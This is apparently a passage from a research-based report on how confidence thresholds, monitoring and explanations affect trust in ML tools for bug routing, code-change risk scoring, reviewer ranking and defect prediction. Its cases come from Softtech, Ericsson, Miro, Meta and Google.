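Softtech also has a way to keep trust in line with performance without explanations. Because the team that fixes a problem closes the report, the company can automatically calculate the share of each day's assignments that were right. Aktas and Yilmaz analyze these daily figures with a change-point detection method called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time). It divides the series into stretches with different average accuracy and penalizes each division, so that ordinary daily variation doesn't count as a change.

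PELT detected three changes in the data from December 2016 to June 2019: the slump after the move off the mainframes, the clerks' recovery, and the launch of IssueTAG. It detected none after the launch, probably because of the monthly retraining. In simulations, a sudden five-point drop took less than three days to detect on average, and a five-point decline spread over 100 days took 31 days.

Real changes took longer to detect. When Aktas and Yilmaz replayed the period after the launch without monthly retraining, PELT detected two drops of four or five points. The first began on 27 April 2018, but PELT didn't flag it until 23 July. The daily figures may also look too good at first, because they include only closed reports, and wrongly assigned reports probably take longer to close.

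Monitoring accuracy can reveal problems that word values wouldn't show. If the bank moved loans to a new team, the word "loan" might still count strongly toward the old one, and the explanation would look sensible even as accuracy fell. Aktas and Yilmaz expect monitoring to increase confidence in the tool, though they didn't test this. It should also reduce confidence when accuracy drops, if staff can see the figures.

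Staff who have only an overall accuracy figure are still like Lena in the earlier example, who knew how often her tool was right but not when. Separate figures for different kinds of report would help a little. Softtech already knows that IssueTAG does worse on reports with attachments, so it could mark those assignments with a note that the tool did not use the attachment. Staff would then know which reports to check first, and could often check them against an attached screenshot.

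## Bug routing at Ericsson: confidence thresholds and explanations on request

The telecoms company Ericsson lets its tool route a bug report by itself only when the tool's confidence score is above a threshold, and people look at the other reports first. Softtech's tool, by contrast, assigns every report, even when its confidence is low. Engineers at Ericsson who receive the reports normally don't see the reasons for the tool's choices, so any match between reliance on the tool and its accuracy has to come mostly from the threshold.

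### How TRR decides

Trouble Report Routing (TRR) handles bug reports for Ericsson's 4G and 5G systems. These have more than 20 modules, from applications down to radio hardware, and the largest module has over 1,000 engineers. *Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* (Borg, Jonsson and colleagues, 2022) studies the tool using tracking data from April 2019 to February 2022 and interviews with nine employees. Two of them built TRR and co-wrote the paper, so their accounts of its success call for some caution.

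Without TRR, engineers from each module look through new reports early in the morning and take the ones they recognise. Senior coordinators then meet to send the rest to modules. TRR can bypass that meeting. It is a logistic regression, a linear classifier much like Softtech's, and uses a report's words along with details such as its severity and the site that submitted it. A model of this kind computes a score zₘ for each module m and turns the scores into probabilities:

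pₘ = exp(zₘ) / Σ exp(zₖ),

where the sum runs over all the modules. The highest probability is TRR's confidence. If it passes the threshold for that module, TRR sends the report straight there. Otherwise TRR attaches a note naming the likeliest modules, and people decide.

From 2017, TRR only attached notes. A 2018 evaluation found that it was right about 50% of the time, compared with 75–78% for the manual process. A manager set a target of 70% by November, and Ericsson put the project on hold after TRR missed it. The team revived the project by having TRR route only the bugs for which its confidence met a threshold, and TRR made its first assignment without human involvement on 10 April 2019.

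### What the threshold trades

In this invented example, a tool would be right on 60 of 100 reports. Its confidence is at least 95% on 30 reports, and it is right on 27 of them. It is right on 15 of the 20 reports between 80% and 95%, on 10 of the 20 between 50% and 80%, and on 8 of the remaining 30. The cost columns below count 1 for each report a person has to route, and either 5 or 2 for each wrong automatic assignment.

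| Threshold | Routed automatically | Wrong | Accuracy | Cost if an error costs 5 | Cost if an error costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | 3 | 90% | 85 | 76 |
| 80% | 50 | 8 | 84% | 90 | 66 |
| 50% | 70 | 18 | 74% | 120 | 66 |
| None | 100 | 40 | 60% | 200 | 80 |

A higher confidence threshold prevents routing errors but leaves more bugs for people to route. The strictest of the four thresholds is best when errors have serious consequences, but a lower one, which routes more bugs automatically, is better when the consequences are minor.

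Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, gives a formula for the break-even point. Let p be the chance that the tool is right, w the cost of a wrong assignment and t the cost of asking a person. If a right assignment costs nothing, automatic routing is at least as cheap when (1 − p)w ≤ t, which means

p ≥ 1 − t/w.

With t = 1 and w = 5, the tool should route a report only if its recommendation is at least 80% likely to be right. But this assumes that people always choose correctly, and Ericsson's coordinators didn't. If people are right with probability h and their errors do as much harm as the tool's, the expected loss from asking a person is t + (1 − h)w, and the break-even point falls to h − t/w, which is 55% when h = 75%.

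Many module teams at Ericsson wanted TRR to send them a bug report only when its confidence was 98% or 99%. But the manager of one high-level module was happy with about 50%, because she compared TRR with what would happen without it. Most reports went to her module by default, so a misrouted one would probably have reached her anyway.

### Results in the field

TRR routed about 30% of reports automatically, and 75% of those went to the module that eventually resolved them. That roughly equals the coordinators' accuracy, but the comparison favors TRR because the coordinators' figure covers all kinds of report, while TRR routed only those with the highest confidence scores. Coordinators might have done better than 75% on those reports.

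TRR's first choice was right on about 50% of all reports, including those it left to people. Out of 1,000 reports, it would be right on 500 and would route 225 of those, along with 75 of the 500 it got wrong. The threshold therefore let through 45% of the right predictions and 15% of the wrong ones, so its discrimination, the difference between the two rates, was 30 percentage points. Borg and colleagues also give the overall accuracy as 62.5%, which would reduce the discrimination to 16 points. But 62.5% is halfway between 50% and the 75% accuracy on routed reports, so it may just be the average of the two.

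Ericsson also resolved automatically routed reports about 21% faster. Borg and colleagues measured the time from a report's submission to a finished fix, leaving out final testing and release. A plain comparison would have been unfair, because the reports TRR is sure about may also be easier to fix. So they worked with Ericsson's experts to draw a diagram of what affects what in the process, and concluded from it that they had to adjust for TRR's uncertainty. They then fitted the model

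log T = β₁ + β₂U + β₃R + error,

where T is the handling time, U is TRR's uncertainty and R records whether TRR or a person routed the report. The 21% comes from β₃.

The adjustment can work only if, at the same level of confidence, TRR routed some reports and people routed others. This happened because thresholds differed between modules and changed over time. But bugs may also be fixed faster in some modules or periods than in others, and the model includes neither module nor period. Ericsson couldn't resolve this by switching TRR off for randomly chosen teams. The estimate also applies only to reports above the thresholds, and Borg and colleagues warn against taking it as a reason to route every report with TRR.

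TRR plausibly saves some time because it doesn't wait for the coordinators' meeting. In one case, somebody in North America filed a report between 2 and 3 a.m. Swedish time, TRR routed it at 4 a.m., and a team in Asia picked it up within an hour. For about half of the reports TRR routed, the next meeting was more than eight hours away. Part of the gain may therefore come from routing reports at night, which even a less accurate tool could do.

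### Who paid for the errors

Trust in TRR suffered most when it made the same mistake repeatedly. A manager in a low-level module said that when a new kind of issue appeared, five similar reports might arrive within days, and TRR would send them all to the same wrong place. This was one error made five times, but the engineers reacted with "Why do we have this thing? Why?" TRR also confused radio products, radio software and radio hardware. For a time, the radio module asked the team to switch off automatic routing to it.

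The same manager didn't believe in the approach at first but gradually came to see its benefits. A maintenance leader in the module still thought the drawbacks outweighed the benefits, but expected the tool's decisions to improve. Differences in accuracy can't fully explain why this module was more sceptical than others, because TRR was right on 65–85% of the reports it routed there from mid-2020, and on about 80% for one of the high-level modules that welcomed it.

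The consequences of an error differed more. The high-level manager estimated that TRR saved her module up to 50 hours a week because fewer reports were sent there by mistake. Low-level engineers who received a misrouted report had to show that the fault lay elsewhere, often without being able to say where, and colleagues told them to look harder because TRR had assigned them the report. The maintenance leader, whose budget for bug reports was shrinking, said that 80% accuracy wasn't good enough.

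TRR could cause delays even when its assignment counted as correct. Like Softtech's tool, it learned from who had closed each past report, but that isn't always who should investigate first. Low-level engineers often need the higher modules' analysis before they can start, and TRR sometimes skipped those modules. The abstract of the journal version of *Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* presents this as the most important drawback. Accuracy figures don't show the problem because the low-level module eventually closes the report.

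Separate thresholds gave modules some control over this risk, but the TRR team lowered thresholds in 2020 to route more reports. The team opposed exempting the low-level module altogether because it feared setting a bad example. Coordinators were glad to share the blame, and one said the modules "don't hate us as much".

### Reasons only on request

When asked directly, no interviewee called the lack of explanations a major issue. Most could remember a strange assignment, though, and some had seen angry emails about one.

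For such disputes, the TRR team built a browser plugin that extracts the words and other features behind a prediction. Not all users have the plugin, and the team has used it case by case. One developer said that there was usually "a quite plausible explanation", and that a list of technical keywords could be very convincing. This suggests that explanations can settle disputes, but it doesn't show whether the outcomes were correct.

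A coordinator and the maintenance leader said clearly that they didn't want details of how TRR reached its predictions. The maintenance leader said that if accuracy was "at least 85%", the reasoning behind a prediction was "not so interesting for us to know". TRR didn't reach 85%, so his answer is a weak argument for leaving out reasons at 75% accuracy.

The team's main argument for hiding reasons by default is that it saves users' attention. TRR works in the background and users don't have to do anything, which made it easier to introduce. A recipient has to read the bug report anyway, so an explanation that lists words from it may add little. If the threshold has already removed most of the doubtful cases, checking reasons for the rest could waste more time than it saves.

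However, a recipient who disagrees with an assignment has nobody to argue with. A high-level project manager said, "You just cannot fight a machine." A coordinator welcomed being able to avoid endless discussions by pointing to TRR, but this may silence a valid objection. The attached notes, in which TRR named a likely module without routing the report, had a better effect. Engineers who disagreed began writing down why, and the discussion started before anyone had wasted time on a fix.

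Several people also misunderstood what TRR did. One coordinator thought it only made recommendations, another wasn't sure, and the maintenance leader was wrong about when it acted. Unlike keywords, a line such as "TRR routed this automatically, 96% confidence, no coordinator has seen it" would have corrected this, and it would take seconds to read.

Borg and colleagues suggest short training and a "tell me more" button for those who want reasons. The button seems better than a plugin that only some people have, because recipients could decide when to look. It could also show similar trouble reports that engineers have already resolved, so recipients could compare them with the new one. *CREST* (2025) describes later work at Ericsson on finding such reports.

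### When a threshold is enough

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the tool's accuracy, so that the tool is right on 80% of the reports to which it gives 80%. Researchers often measure the mismatch by expected calibration error (ECE). They sort N predictions into bands by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in band b, and the other two terms are the band's accuracy and average confidence.

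A low ECE doesn't make a confidence score useful. If a tool is right 60% of the time and gives every report a confidence of 60%, its ECE is zero, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that, for routing, a score only has to rank riskier cases lower. The confidence values can be inaccurate as long as somebody checks how accurate the tool is above the chosen threshold.

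Gupta tested confidence thresholds on a public collection of 47,837 IT support tickets in eight categories. He trained a logistic regression that sorted 84.7% of the test tickets correctly. With a threshold of 0.60, it handled 70.5% of them at 95.0% accuracy, and with 0.90 it handled 33.7% at 99.4%. His figures imply that it correctly sorted about 85% of tickets scoring between 0.60 and 0.70, so the scores understated its accuracy. Gupta had chosen 0.60 by trying several thresholds on separate tickets, which made up for this. At an error cost of 5, that threshold cut the total cost by 38%.

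TRR probably had the opposite fault, overconfidence. Its confidence was above 95% for 29% of reports, and it routed about the same share with 75% accuracy. The two sets of reports may not be identical, but they must overlap a great deal unless the thresholds worked very strangely. If a module's threshold was set at 95%, about one in four of the routed reports would probably have been wrong, rather than the expected one in 20.

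New kinds of bug are harder to deal with because TRR's probabilities have to add up to 1 across the modules it knows, so it can't mark a report as unfamiliar or as belonging to none of them. If a new fault produces reports full of radio terms, TRR can give the radio module a very high probability, and a stricter threshold may not stop those reports. Retraining, which Ericsson now does weekly, helps only after engineers have resolved some of the new reports. Until then, people need a way to tell the team about a run of similar errors, which TRR's feedback button provides. Reports with hardly any text, such as those that just point to attached logs, are probably safer because they give the model little basis for strongly favouring one module.

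### Language models and their confidence

Language models can help bug routing keep up with changes in teams and products, because they can look up current information. Miro, which makes an online workspace, has nearly 100 engineering teams. According to HKU SPACE AI Hub's copy of Miro's account (2026), a trained classifier needs retraining when teams merge or products change, and it may lack examples for a new team. Miro's system instead retrieves documentation, code changes and past tickets, and passes them to a language model along with the bug report. It also processes screenshots and videos, which IssueTAG does not use.

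ZenML's *AI-Powered Bug Routing System Using RAG and Multimodal Processing* reports that the model, Claude Sonnet 4, chose the right team 75% of the time and included it in its top three 95% of the time. *How Miro uses Amazon Bedrock to boost software bug routing accuracy*, by Pavlov, Romantsov and colleagues, credits the system with six times fewer reassignments and five times faster resolution. It appears on the website of Amazon, which sells the underlying service. The gap between 75% and 95% suggests that a shortlist would help when the model is unsure, if there is a reliable way to tell when it is.

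A model's stated confidence may not show which of its answers are right. Gupta had four smaller language models sort 1,000 tickets and give a confidence for each answer. With examples in its prompt, GPT-4o-mini gave every ticket a confidence of 1.000 and was right on 45.9%. Gupta then recalibrated each score by replacing it with the accuracy seen at that score on other tickets. This changed every 1.000 to 0.480 and cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.541 to 0.021, but all the tickets still had the same score. After recalibration, seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt had no tickets above the 80% break-even point. The eighth, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, had 19, all sorted correctly.

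These models saw at most 24 examples and no definitions of the categories, while the logistic regression had learned from 33,486 labelled tickets. Stronger models with better instructions should be more accurate, but greater accuracy doesn't guarantee better confidence scores. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate wasn't the best calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026), a preregistered study, found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average. Neither study was about bug reports.

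A separately trained score may work better than asking the model how confident it is. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared several scores for one small model's answers to mostly reading-comprehension questions. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.07, but it took just eight different values across 10,705 answers and ranked right answers above wrong ones little better than chance. A simple classifier they trained on the model's internal state had a worse ECE, 0.22, but gave a random right answer a higher score than a random wrong one about 88% of the time. That made it the better choice for a threshold, although it transferred only modestly to other sets of questions.

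Salesforce's engineers reached a similar conclusion when they built BugWiser, which classifies customers' bugs by type and cause (Sethuraman, Ghose and colleagues, *How AI Reduced Customer Bug Triage*). They started with language models but found that these couldn't provide the consistent behaviour, confidence scores and explanations they needed. They then trained a smaller model on past engineering decisions to classify the bugs and kept a language model to write summaries. Each prediction comes with a confidence score and the evidence behind it, and engineers review the less confident ones. About 90% of predictions went through unchanged, but that figure may include some that no engineer checked, because BugWiser can accept confident predictions automatically.

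## Change-risk scores and reviewer rankings at Meta

Meta's Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a code change (a "diff" at Meta) is to cause a production incident, meaning a serious fault that affects users. Ericsson's tool acts without human approval when its confidence is high, but at Meta an engineer whose change scores high may have to wait, give a reason for going ahead or get approval from an extra reviewer, whom a second model picks. Meta published two randomised trials of this arrangement in 2026.

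### From a code change to a number

Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, describe how Meta built the score. They took a public language model for code, trained it further on Meta's past code changes, and then fine-tuned it on labelled examples. Each example has the change's title, its test plan (the commands its author ran to check it) and the changed code, followed by a 1 if the change caused an incident and a 0 if it didn't. For a new change x, the program leaves off the label and reads the probability that the model assigns to a 1 coming next:

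score(x) = P(next token is "1" | x).

The language model outputs only a risk score, with no reason for it. Meta's older model, a logistic regression on about a dozen facts about a change, can list which facts raised the score. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) includes a screenshot of the review page that shows the difference. One line under "Explanations" is about files in the change that have caused incidents before. The line for the language model is "The DRS LLM predicts high risk based on diff content."

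Only 1,981 of 855,282 changes in the training data (0.23%) had caused an incident, so Abreu and colleagues resampled the data until one in six had. A model that fits the resampled data well will overstate the risk of real changes. After correction for the resampling, a score of 0.5 would mean roughly a 1% chance of an incident. Meta mostly avoids this problem by using ranks, such as the riskiest 5% of changes, instead of the raw score.

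Even so, most warnings are false alarms. The test data had 181,052 changes and 305 incidents, and the 5% of changes scored riskiest contained 26.2% of them. That is about 80 incidents in 9,050 flagged changes, or one in 113. An engineer who assumed every flagged change was harmless would be right 99% of the time, and would learn little from experience about when to take a warning seriously.

### Deciding what may ship

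Meta used to freeze large parts of its code during busy periods such as the Christmas shopping season. The score lets Meta hold back only the riskiest changes. The table shows the share of past incidents that each method would have caught. Holding back a random 10% of changes, for example, would catch about 10% of incidents.

| Changes held back | Used for | Caught by logistic regression | Caught by the language model |
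|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Weekends | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | Periods of medium impact on users | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | Periods of high impact, such as Black Friday | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The language model's advantage is large when Meta holds back only a small share of changes, and almost disappears when Meta holds back half of them. The model did about as well in another part of the company, whose changes it had not been trained on.

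The best-known result comes from the simpler model, a logistic regression. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta used it to hold back 16% of changes during the winter 2023 freeze. Compared with the previous winter, engineers shipped 42% more changes and there were 52% fewer incidents.

This compares two years and is not an experiment, so traffic, testing and the changes themselves may also have differed. Mockus and colleagues' test on past data suggests that the model wasn't the only cause. Before the model, experts listed risky parts of the code, and gating changes to those parts held back 27.3% of all changes and caught 38% of incidents. The model would have caught 60.8% while holding back the same share of changes, which cuts the incidents that slip through by a little over a third.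 The actual fall was more than half, with less gating and more changes shipped, which is more than that test would predict.

Meta now also uses low scores to let some changes ship without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which also requires changes to pass other checks, including review by a language model. By default, a change written by a person must score among the safest 5%, while for some trusted automated sources the safest 50% qualify. The system has shipped over 331,000 changes. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, but it selects changes that look safe, so the gap doesn't show what human reviewers would have added. Explanations don't help when a change wrongly gets a low score, because nobody may be looking at it.

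Amazon Prime Video has a similar problem with freezes during live sport. Kurup, Suh and colleagues' *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* uses a language model only to measure properties of a change, such as the complexity of its code, and a sum of decision trees to turn these measurements into a prediction. An engineer could at least read and check the measurements. On past data, 93% of the model's warnings were right and it caught 79% of the risky changes. But 5% of the changes in that data were risky. If only 0.17% had been, as in Meta's test data, fewer than a third of the warnings would have been right at the same error rates. Kurup and colleagues plan to try the model during live events, with people making the final decision.

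### Reasons and highlights

Meta's engineers asked early on for explanations of why a change scored high. These were awkward to give even for the logistic regression. According to Mockus and colleagues, more reviewers and more test coverage raised the score, probably because engineers add both to changes they already consider dangerous. Displaying these reasons would look like advice to test less. Many of the possible inputs were strongly correlated, so Meta could swap them without losing accuracy, and it chose a set that suggested sensible actions.

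That choice was reasonable, but it shows how little an engineer can learn from a faithful explanation. Although the listed reasons determine the score, another set of inputs would have predicted incidents equally well and produced different reasons. Neither set would establish what made the change dangerous.

For the language model, Liu and colleagues avoided written reasons because the model might invent them. They highlight parts of the change instead, using the model's attention weights. If H is the number of attention heads (parallel sets of weights) in the last layer, and Aₕᵢ is the weight that head h gives to piece i of the input, that piece gets

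wᵢ = (1/H) Σ Aₕᵢ,

summed over the heads. The program averages these weights over each line, scores each block of neighbouring changed lines by adding up its 20 highest line scores, and highlights the top blocks. Unlike the word weights in GPT2SP, these weights don't add up to the prediction and have no plus or minus sign. Liu and colleagues say plainly that they don't claim the highlights are faithful to the model's reasoning.

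They tested the highlights on changes that had caused real outages, in which engineers had marked the lines at fault. The top two blocks included a faulty line in 53.85% of the changes and made up 26.28% of the changed lines on average. Picking a quarter of the lines at random would find a single faulty line about a quarter of the time, so the highlights probably help. However, adding up line scores favours longer blocks, which are more likely to contain the fault anyway, and they didn't compare the highlights with the two longest blocks. The test set also seems to have been small, since 53.85% fits 14 out of 26 changes.

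The test included only faulty changes, which is a bigger limitation. In everyday use, about 99% of flagged changes are harmless, and the tool highlights two blocks in those as well. Nobody has measured whether engineers can tell a highlight on a real fault from one on harmless code.

Of 55 pieces of feedback from early users, 48 were negative. Some users complained that the tool highlighted test files, automatically generated code or boilerplate. Others pointed out that a highlighted block might have lowered the model's risk score, which attention weights can't rule out. Unhappy users may have been more likely to respond, but this last complaint describes a real flaw, because an engineer could spend ten minutes checking the safest code in the change. In August 2025, Meta said that it would increasingly use written explanations, and called the explainability of language models an open area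 of research.

### How the reviewer ranking learns

When a change scores high, a second model picks the extra reviewer. It uses LambdaMART, a learning-to-rank method, to give each candidate a score s, then sorts the candidates by that score.

Most models learn by adjusting their scores a little at a time in whichever direction reduces the error. Burges, Ragno and Le, in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*, explain why this fails for rankings. The quality of a ranking depends only on the order, so a small adjustment usually changes nothing, and then one more suddenly swaps two people. Their solution, LambdaRank, compares candidates in pairs. If i should be above j, it pushes i's score up and j's score down by

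λᵢⱼ = |ΔZᵢⱼ| / (1 + exp(sᵢ − sⱼ)),

where ΔZᵢⱼ is the change in the quality of the whole list if the two swapped places. The push is therefore strongest when a pair is badly out of order and the mistake is costly, for example because it affects the top of the list.

LambdaMART, as Burges (2010) explains in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, is the version that uses decision trees. It adds up the pushes on each candidate and fits a small tree that predicts them from facts about the candidates, such as how many comments they have written. It adds a fraction η of the tree's output to the scores, works out the new pushes and fits another tree. The final score is the sum over all the trees:

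s(x) = η Σ fₖ(x).

### Three candidates for one review

Before the model can be trained, someone has to decide the right order of reviewers. Meta's older recommender learned from records of who had acted on past changes. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues replaced those records with a weighted label for risky changes. The weights below are slightly simplified from the paper, and the three candidates are invented. Mei wrote most of the changed file but has hardly worked with the author of the change. Jonas works with the author every day but barely knows the file, and Dana is in between.

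| What the label measures | Weight | Mei | Dana | Jonas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the author's changes | 35% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Experience with the changed files | 25% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Comments on related changes | 15% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Comments exchanged with the author | 10% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Reviews exchanged with the author | 10% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| How recent the activity is | 5% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
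| **Label** | | **0.44** | **0.52** | **0.66** |
| Label if the first two weights were 10% and 50% | | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

Jonas comes first and Mei last. If the label gave 50% to file experience and 10% to time spent on the author's changes, the order would be reversed. Data can't show which weights are right, because they express a policy on who counts as a good reviewer. In Meta's policy, 55% of the label depends on the candidate's relationship with the author, so a stranger who knows the file perfectly can score at most 45%. A good argument for this is that people who work together understand each other's code, but a close colleague may also share the author's blind spots.

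Suppose that, partway through training, the model scores Mei 1.2, Dana 1.0 and Jonas 0.7, the reverse of their order by label. NDCG, a common measure of ranking quality, divides each person's label by log₂(1 + position), adds up the results and compares the total with the best possible one. Swapping Mei and Jonas would raise NDCG by 0.093, and swapping Dana with either of them would change it much less. The pushes add up to +0.067 for Jonas, +0.006 for Dana and −0.072 for Mei. Training then builds the next tree by searching for facts that separate people like Jonas from people like Mei.

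If Mei asks why she is third, she won't find the reason in any one of the many trees, because each tree only corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Her score also means nothing by itself, because training determines only the differences between scores. Her position therefore depends as much on Dana's and Jonas's scores as on her own. She could drop to fourth if another of the author's colleagues became available, even though nothing about her had changed.

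A list of the model's most important inputs wouldn't answer her question, because feature importance is averaged over many rankings and might not describe hers. The total number of comments a candidate has written accounts for 38% of the model's feature importance, and the number of earlier changes the candidate made to the files accounts for 6%. Although Paraspatki and colleagues say the model emphasises recent engagement, its three new measures of recent activity together account for less than 4%.

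The table would be a better explanation. Mei could see that she lost because of her relationship with the author, and an engineering manager could object to the weights. The table describes the target the model learned to imitate, not the model itself, so it would sometimes disagree with the actual ranking, but those disagreements would also be worth examining.

### The two trials

In the first trial, Paraspatki and colleagues randomly assigned 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% to the usual review process or a new one. In the new process, the tool added a reviewer chosen by the older recommender. Authors could clear the risk warning by getting approval from that reviewer or another highly ranked one, or by adding a way to switch the change off safely. Authors who tried to ship without doing either got a prompt, which they could bypass by giving a short reason.

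The trial ran for five weeks. All the differences below are relative to the usual process.

| Outcome | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Changes whose final version fell below the risk threshold | +9.56% | below 0.01 |
| Changes that authors abandoned | +13.09% | 0.01 |
| Comments | +6.18% | below 0.01 |
| Versions of each change | +4.89% | below 0.01 |
| Time reviewers spent looking at the change | +0.97% | below 0.01 |
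| Time from publication to shipping | +0.45% | 0.02 |
| Rejections | No significant difference | 0.44 |

This is good evidence that the process changed what people did while adding almost no time. The size of the main effect is harder to judge because the starting rate isn't given. For example, if 20% of changes ended below the threshold before, about 22% would now.

The trial can't isolate the effect of the highlights, because it tested several measures together and the highlights may not have been one of them. The review page shows a warning and highlighted code on high-risk changes, but the only differences described between the groups are the reviewer and the prompt, so both groups may have seen the same highlights.

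A lower score also doesn't show that an incident was prevented, as Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge. Some authors surely made their changes safer. But the model takes the test plan as input, so an author might lower the score by describing the tests at greater length without running more. Splitting a risky change in two could also get both halves under the threshold. Authors may also have resubmitted some abandoned changes in another form.

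Counting incidents directly would have needed a much larger trial. If one flagged change in 113 causes an incident, each group would have had about 70 incidents. Detecting a 10% reduction with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level would take about 170,000 changes per group, or two years at the trial's pace. Meta's use of the score as a substitute is understandable, but it means the same model is used both to identify dangerous changes and to judge whether the treatment worked.

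For the second trial, Paraspatki and colleagues used the same process to compare the older recommender with the new ranking on 5,372 changes from the riskiest 2.5%. Over two weeks, reviewers picked by the new ranking made 9.94% more comments and accepted 7.77% more changes. Reviewers overall spent 10.79% longer looking at the changes (p = 0.04). The total number of comments, the number of rejections and the share of changes that ended below the risk threshold did not change significantly.

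The new ranking found people who were more willing to take part, but there is no sign yet that the changes became safer. The extra acceptances could mean that reviewers understood the code well enough to approve it, or that the ranking, which favours people close to the author, found friendlier reviewers. The longer viewing time supports the first explanation, but one p-value of 0.04 among a dozen outcomes is weak evidence.

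Both trials assigned changes rather than engineers to groups, so the same engineer could appear in both groups. An engineer stopped by the prompt on one change might have been more careful with a later, unprompted change, which would make the measured effect too small. The trials were also short, and engineers may pay less attention to a prompt after seeing it many times.

### What a bypass could reveal

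A prompt that people can bypass is useful for studying trust because it records when they disagree with the tool. During the winter 2023 freeze, engineers bypassed the gate by giving a reason for 5.7% of all changes, or about a third of those held back. Paraspatki and colleagues call the bypass rate in the first trial low but give no figure. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that engineers agreed with the warning, since asking a colleague for approval may have been easier than justifying a bypass.

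Engineers' trust is well calibrated if the warnings they bypass are mostly false alarms. Meta could check this more easily than most companies because it traces each incident to the change that caused it. Engineers are good at spotting false alarms if bypassed changes cause incidents much less often than the one-in-113 rate for all flagged changes, and no better than chance if the rates are the same. Changes that engineers fix or abandon are less informative because the original versions never ship. To test whether the highlights help engineers recognise false alarms, Meta could show them on a random half of flagged changes and compare the incident rates of bypassed changes with and without highlights.

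## Defect prediction: whether explanation methods agree

Meta's risk score is a recent example of defect prediction, where much of the research on explanations in software engineering began. *Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (Haji Mohammadkhani, 2023) reviewed 24 studies. Defect prediction was their most common task, and they had no standard way to measure the quality of an explanation. Researchers have since tried several explanation methods on the same predictions and often got different reasons for them.

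### Google's readable warning

Google's early defect predictor hardly needed an explanation method. Lewis and Ou (2011), in *What's the problem?*, describe how it counted the bug fixes in each file's history and flagged the top 10% of files. They liked the rule because it was easy to explain and nobody could argue with the number. But teams complained that files stayed on the list after their problems had been solved, so Google gave recent fixes more weight:

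score = Σ 1 / (1 + exp(12 − 12tᵢ)),

where tᵢ is the time of fix i, from 0 at the start of the code base to 1 now. A fix made today adds 0.5 to the score, and one made halfway through the history adds about 0.002. Reviewers saw a warning on flagged files in the code review tool.

In *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*, Lewis, Lin and colleagues (2013) tested a bug prediction tool with developers. According to a review with the same title (Peters, 2013), they had first shown volunteers the output of this kind of rule and of a more elaborate algorithm. The volunteers wanted to know why a file was flagged, to see the files causing trouble now, and to get warnings they could act on. The deployed tool met the first two requests, but Lewis and colleagues found "no identifiable change in developer behavior" when they compared developers before and after its launch.

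A comparison over time could miss a small effect, but developers' complaints suggest why there wasn't a large one. *Issues with Google's Bug Prediction Algorithm* (Boyter, 2015) quotes one of the tool's creators as saying that knowing a file was a hot spot gave developers no way to improve it. Fixing a bug raised the file's score, because the score counted bug fixes. Google switched the warnings off, although some teams had found the reports useful for deciding what to restructure.

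Google's explanation was completely faithful because the rule was the whole model, but people still didn't change what they did. Google's later experience with static analysis tools was similar. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) separately lists warnings that developers can't act on and warnings they don't trust.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

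Most defect predictors combine dozens of measurements, or features, such as a file's length and the number of people who have changed it. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides a prediction among the features using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a team's earnings among its members.

Let N be the set of n features, and let v(S) be the model's prediction when it knows only the features in a set S. The credit for feature i is

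φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is how much the prediction changes when i joins S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which the features could arrive.

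Suppose a model predicts the risk of a defect in a file that is large and has had recent bug fixes. It predicts 10% given neither fact, 20% given only the size, 30% given only the fixes and 70% given both. If size is added first, it raises the prediction by 10 points and the fixes raise it by another 50. If the fixes are added first, they raise it by 20 points and size raises it by another 40. Averaged over both orders, size contributes 25 points and the fixes contribute 35, which add up to the 60-point difference between 10% and 70%.

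Calculating exact credits requires four predictions for two features but about 67 million for 26, so SHAP usually estimates them from a sample of combinations. It also has to approximate v(S), because most models can't run with features missing. It does this by filling in the missing features with values from other files and averaging the resulting predictions. If the features are related, this can create unrealistic files, such as one with 10 lines of code and 40 methods, and the credits then depend partly on the model's predictions for those files.

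### How correct calculations can disagree

BreakDown, another popular method, also divides up the whole prediction but adds the features in a single order. A greedy version starts with the feature that moves the prediction most by itself. LIME, the method Softtech used, fits a simple model to altered copies of the input and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. The table shows the results of all three methods for the invented file, using a simplified LIME that counts only the original and copies with one feature removed.

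| Method | Credit for size | Credit for recent fixes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, calculated exactly | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| BreakDown, starting with the fixes | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| LIME, using only the closest copies | 40 | 50 | 90 |

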